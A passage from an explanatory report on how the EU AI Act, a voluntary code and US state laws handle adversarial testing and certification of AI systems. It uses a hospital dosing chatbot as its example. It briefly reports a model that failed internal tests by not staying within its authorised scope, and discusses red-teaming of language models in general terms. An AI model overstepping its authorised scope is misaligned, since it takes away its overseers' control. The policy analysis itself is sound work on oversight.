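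Under a related rule, when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the new developer without a list of known failures. An assessor who finds such a sentence should ask why the developer built a medical product on that system.

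### Who checks the evidence

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment, the developer carries out the assessment itself under Annex VI. It checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical file and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the file. No outsider has to see a failed test result before the system goes on sale. The authorities can demand the file later, but they must have a reason.

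The Commission can extend third-party assessment to these systems if self-assessment proves ineffective, taking into account whether enough notified bodies are available. So far the law requires third-party assessment only for some biometric systems. If the police or immigration authorities will use one of those, a public authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

Under Annex VII, a notified body can require the developer to supply more evidence or run further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It has access to the training and test data where relevant, including remotely. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, once it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking and found them insufficient.

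The hospital's assessor can therefore treat the missing Spanish tests as a reason to order some. She doesn't have to accept 520 clean prompts from the developer's own staff, and can hire two outside teams. Her limited access to the model's parameters may hamper her, because some of the most effective automated attacks use them to calculate which text will make the model fail. If she can only type messages into the chatbot, her tests represent a weaker attacker than a thief who has stolen the model. She would have to show that ordinary access was insufficient before asking for more, and the difference between the two kinds of attack is probably her best argument.

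As under other EU product law, the notified body must refuse a certificate if the system doesn't comply. If the fault lies in the training data, the developer must retrain the system before reapplying. If the system complies, the certificate must identify it and state any conditions for the certificate's validity.

Medical devices follow their own procedure, with parts of Annex VII added. The original Act already added the notified body's power to require and run tests. The Omnibus adds the assessment of the developer's quality management system and regular audits, during which the notified body may test again. However, Annex VII allows these extra tests for systems certified under the AI Act, and the chatbot would be certified under medical-device law. The intention seems to be to allow the tests for medical devices too, but a developer could use the wording to contest a surprise test.

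Annex VII doesn't specify a minimum effort or the skills a testing team needs. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may assess the AI in them for a transitional period, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus introduces codes for types of AI technology, so that a body's designation shows which kinds of system it is competent to assess. A code can show that a body has staff who understand language models, but testing them with planted flaws would be a better way to find out whether they could have thought of attempt 214.

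In exceptional cases, a system may reach users before its assessment is finished. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) covers this derogation. An authority can temporarily authorise a system for reasons such as protecting life and health. An epidemic, for example, could justify using a triage tool whose adversarial tests were incomplete. Authorisation would not replace the missing results, so the authority ought to set a deadline for the developer to supply them.

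### Standards that are still missing

Harmonised standards could turn these general duties into specific tests. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting separate standards for risk management (prEN 18228), accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2), cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and conformity assessment (prEN 18285). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. In July 2026, the Omnibus still listed the late arrival of standards as a reason for delay.

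A developer of face-recognition software, like a toymaker, can assess its own product instead of using an outside assessor only once standards exist and it has applied them in full. Switching to self-assessment does not make the software any less dangerous, so it is justified only if the standards specify the tests well enough that an outside assessment would add little. That is plausible for measuring accuracy but doubtful for open-ended attacks.

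CEN and CENELEC have also published a technical report, *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*. It looks for gaps in existing certification schemes and lists measurement among the technical difficulties. Technical reports of this kind offer guidance, and following them does not create a presumption of conformity.

Until the standards are published, the developer must describe in detail how it has met each requirement and list any other standards it has used. It could list the ISO/IEC drafts on red teaming once they are finished, but the assessor would still have to set her own minimum for the testing.

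Readers of the cybersecurity standard should check whether it has a stopping rule, which says how much testing is enough. If it only lists types of attack, a developer could try each one once and claim the presumption of conformity. The presumption would have some evidence behind it if the standard set a minimum effort and required test teams to show that they can find planted flaws. The committee may well find it hard to agree on such a rule, because the right amount of effort varies so much between products.

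### General-purpose models

A model such as GPT-6 Astra can write poems, review contracts or answer questions about medicines. The Act classifies it as a general-purpose model and doesn't require a conformity assessment for it. No notified body examines it, and it gets no certificate or CE marking.

The Act explicitly requires red-teaming only for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. A separate paragraph requires developers to assess and mitigate those risks at EU level.

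Under the article, testing is a way to find problems. If a test reveals a problem, the developer must mitigate it, but the law doesn't set a result at which the developer must hold the model back. A clean result gives the developer no particular legal benefit. The plainest breach is running no adversarial tests or keeping no record of them, because the article requires both. According to *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, developers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market, and the adversarial testing may be internal or, as appropriate, independent and external.

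The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, is more specific. Companies that sign it promise evaluations of high scientific quality, by qualified teams with enough time and access. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Companies that don't use outside evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

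Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a company from choosing its most flattering transcripts, but five is a small sample. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of transcripts, a sample of five has about a 5 percent chance of including one of them. The AI Office can request more samples and would need to do so to find rare failures.

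Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk within the code's general terms. According to the Omnibus preamble, such codes have limited legal effect and don't give a presumption of conformity, though companies may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A signatory therefore has a recognised way to show compliance, but the Commission can still find that its model breaks the law.

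The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require mitigations and impose fines. These powers resemble a notified body's, but the Commission normally uses them after a model is released. The Omnibus also puts the AI Office in charge of many systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, built the underlying model. If such a system needs third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment.

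For the hospital, this means that the model inside its chatbot may have passed through extensive red teaming without anyone having certified it.

### A failed test with no certifier

According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision was commercially expensive, and it is good evidence that failing an internal test can change a company's plans even without a certifier.

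OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is much less informative about how the next failure will turn out. An outsider can't tell from it how often the model overstepped, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether the company set that rate before it saw the results. When a notified body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and the developer can't lawfully sell the product until it has satisfied an assessor. OpenAI, by contrast, could have released the model with the same results if it had judged the risk acceptable, though the Commission or another authority could have acted afterwards.

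If the company later releases a repaired version, the assessor of any product built on it should ask for the original failures, their cause and the results of a retest on new tasks.

### American state laws

The American states that regulate frontier models mostly judge developers by whether they follow their own plans. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

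Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model that fails a certain test in up to 10 percent of runs, and its new model fails in 9 percent. The company has complied with its framework. A second company with a limit of 1 percent releases a model that fails in 2 percent, and it has broken its framework although its model did better on the test. A law that holds companies to their own limits punishes the safer release here, which looks perverse. But legislators don't have to pick a number for a technology that changes every few months, and a company that publishes a weak limit has to defend it in public.

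Other proposals concern the people who do the checking. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, giving them a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. That comes closer to European conformity assessment, except that the certifiers would also have written the standards, and competition for customers could have tempted them to write easy ones. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report misconduct.

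None of these four texts sets a pass mark for an adversarial test. An auditor under them could confirm that a developer ran the red-team exercise it had promised and reported the results honestly. That check would have caught Arconic, but not a company that promised a weak test and ran it, so a European assessor who receives such an audit should still read the developer's test plan.

### How long the evidence lasts

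Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the other high-risk systems, with possible extensions. Both periods are very long for evidence about attacks on a language model. If the developer updates the chatbot every two months, it will have issued about 30 updates in five years. Suppose each update has a 2 percent chance of weakening a safeguard. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

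1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent

The Act deals with this mainly through substantial modification, a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same user. VDE, a German technical association, notes the exception for changes that the developer has determined in advance and documented. For instance, the hospital's developer might specify monthly updates to the dosing tables. The technical file must then describe the change and the measures that keep the chatbot compliant, with test logs and signed reports.

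This exception is reasonable for dosing tables, because the developer can describe the change exactly and test its effects. It would not work well for "regular improvements to the language model". Nobody can predict what a retrained model will do when a stranger claims to be a nurse, so tests run before the change cannot cover it. An assessor should accept the advance description of a change only if it is specific enough to test.

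Many changes fall between a trivial update and a substantial modification and are hard to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change frequently, and that a change or a new setting may move a system into a different risk category. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Under Annex VII, the developer must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and that body decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate.

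That duty also covers changes that the developer learns about but didn't make. This matters for a chatbot built on another company's model, because the supplier may alter the model on its own servers without touching the hospital's software, and an attack that failed one day could succeed the next. The developer's contract with the supplier should require notice of every change or let the developer stay on a fixed version. The developer should also rerun the old attacks every day in case the notice doesn't come.

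A new attack can defeat a chatbot that nobody has modified, so the rule on substantial modifications doesn't apply. But Article 15 requires the chatbot to stay secure throughout its life, so it may stop complying the day someone publishes the attack. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it can suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the developer corrects the problem. Regular audits will help someone notice the problem, but an attack can spread through an online forum in the months between audits.

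The assessor can deal with much of this in the certificate, since AI Act certificates state any conditions for their validity and medical-device certificates can also carry conditions. For the hospital's chatbot, she might tie approval to a named model version and require a new set of attacks after each change to it. She might also give the developer five working days to test any newly published attack that could plausibly produce dangerous dosing advice, and require it to switch off opioid answers in the meantime. If the developer misses the deadline, approval for those answers should lapse automatically, so that patients' safety doesn't depend on her noticing.
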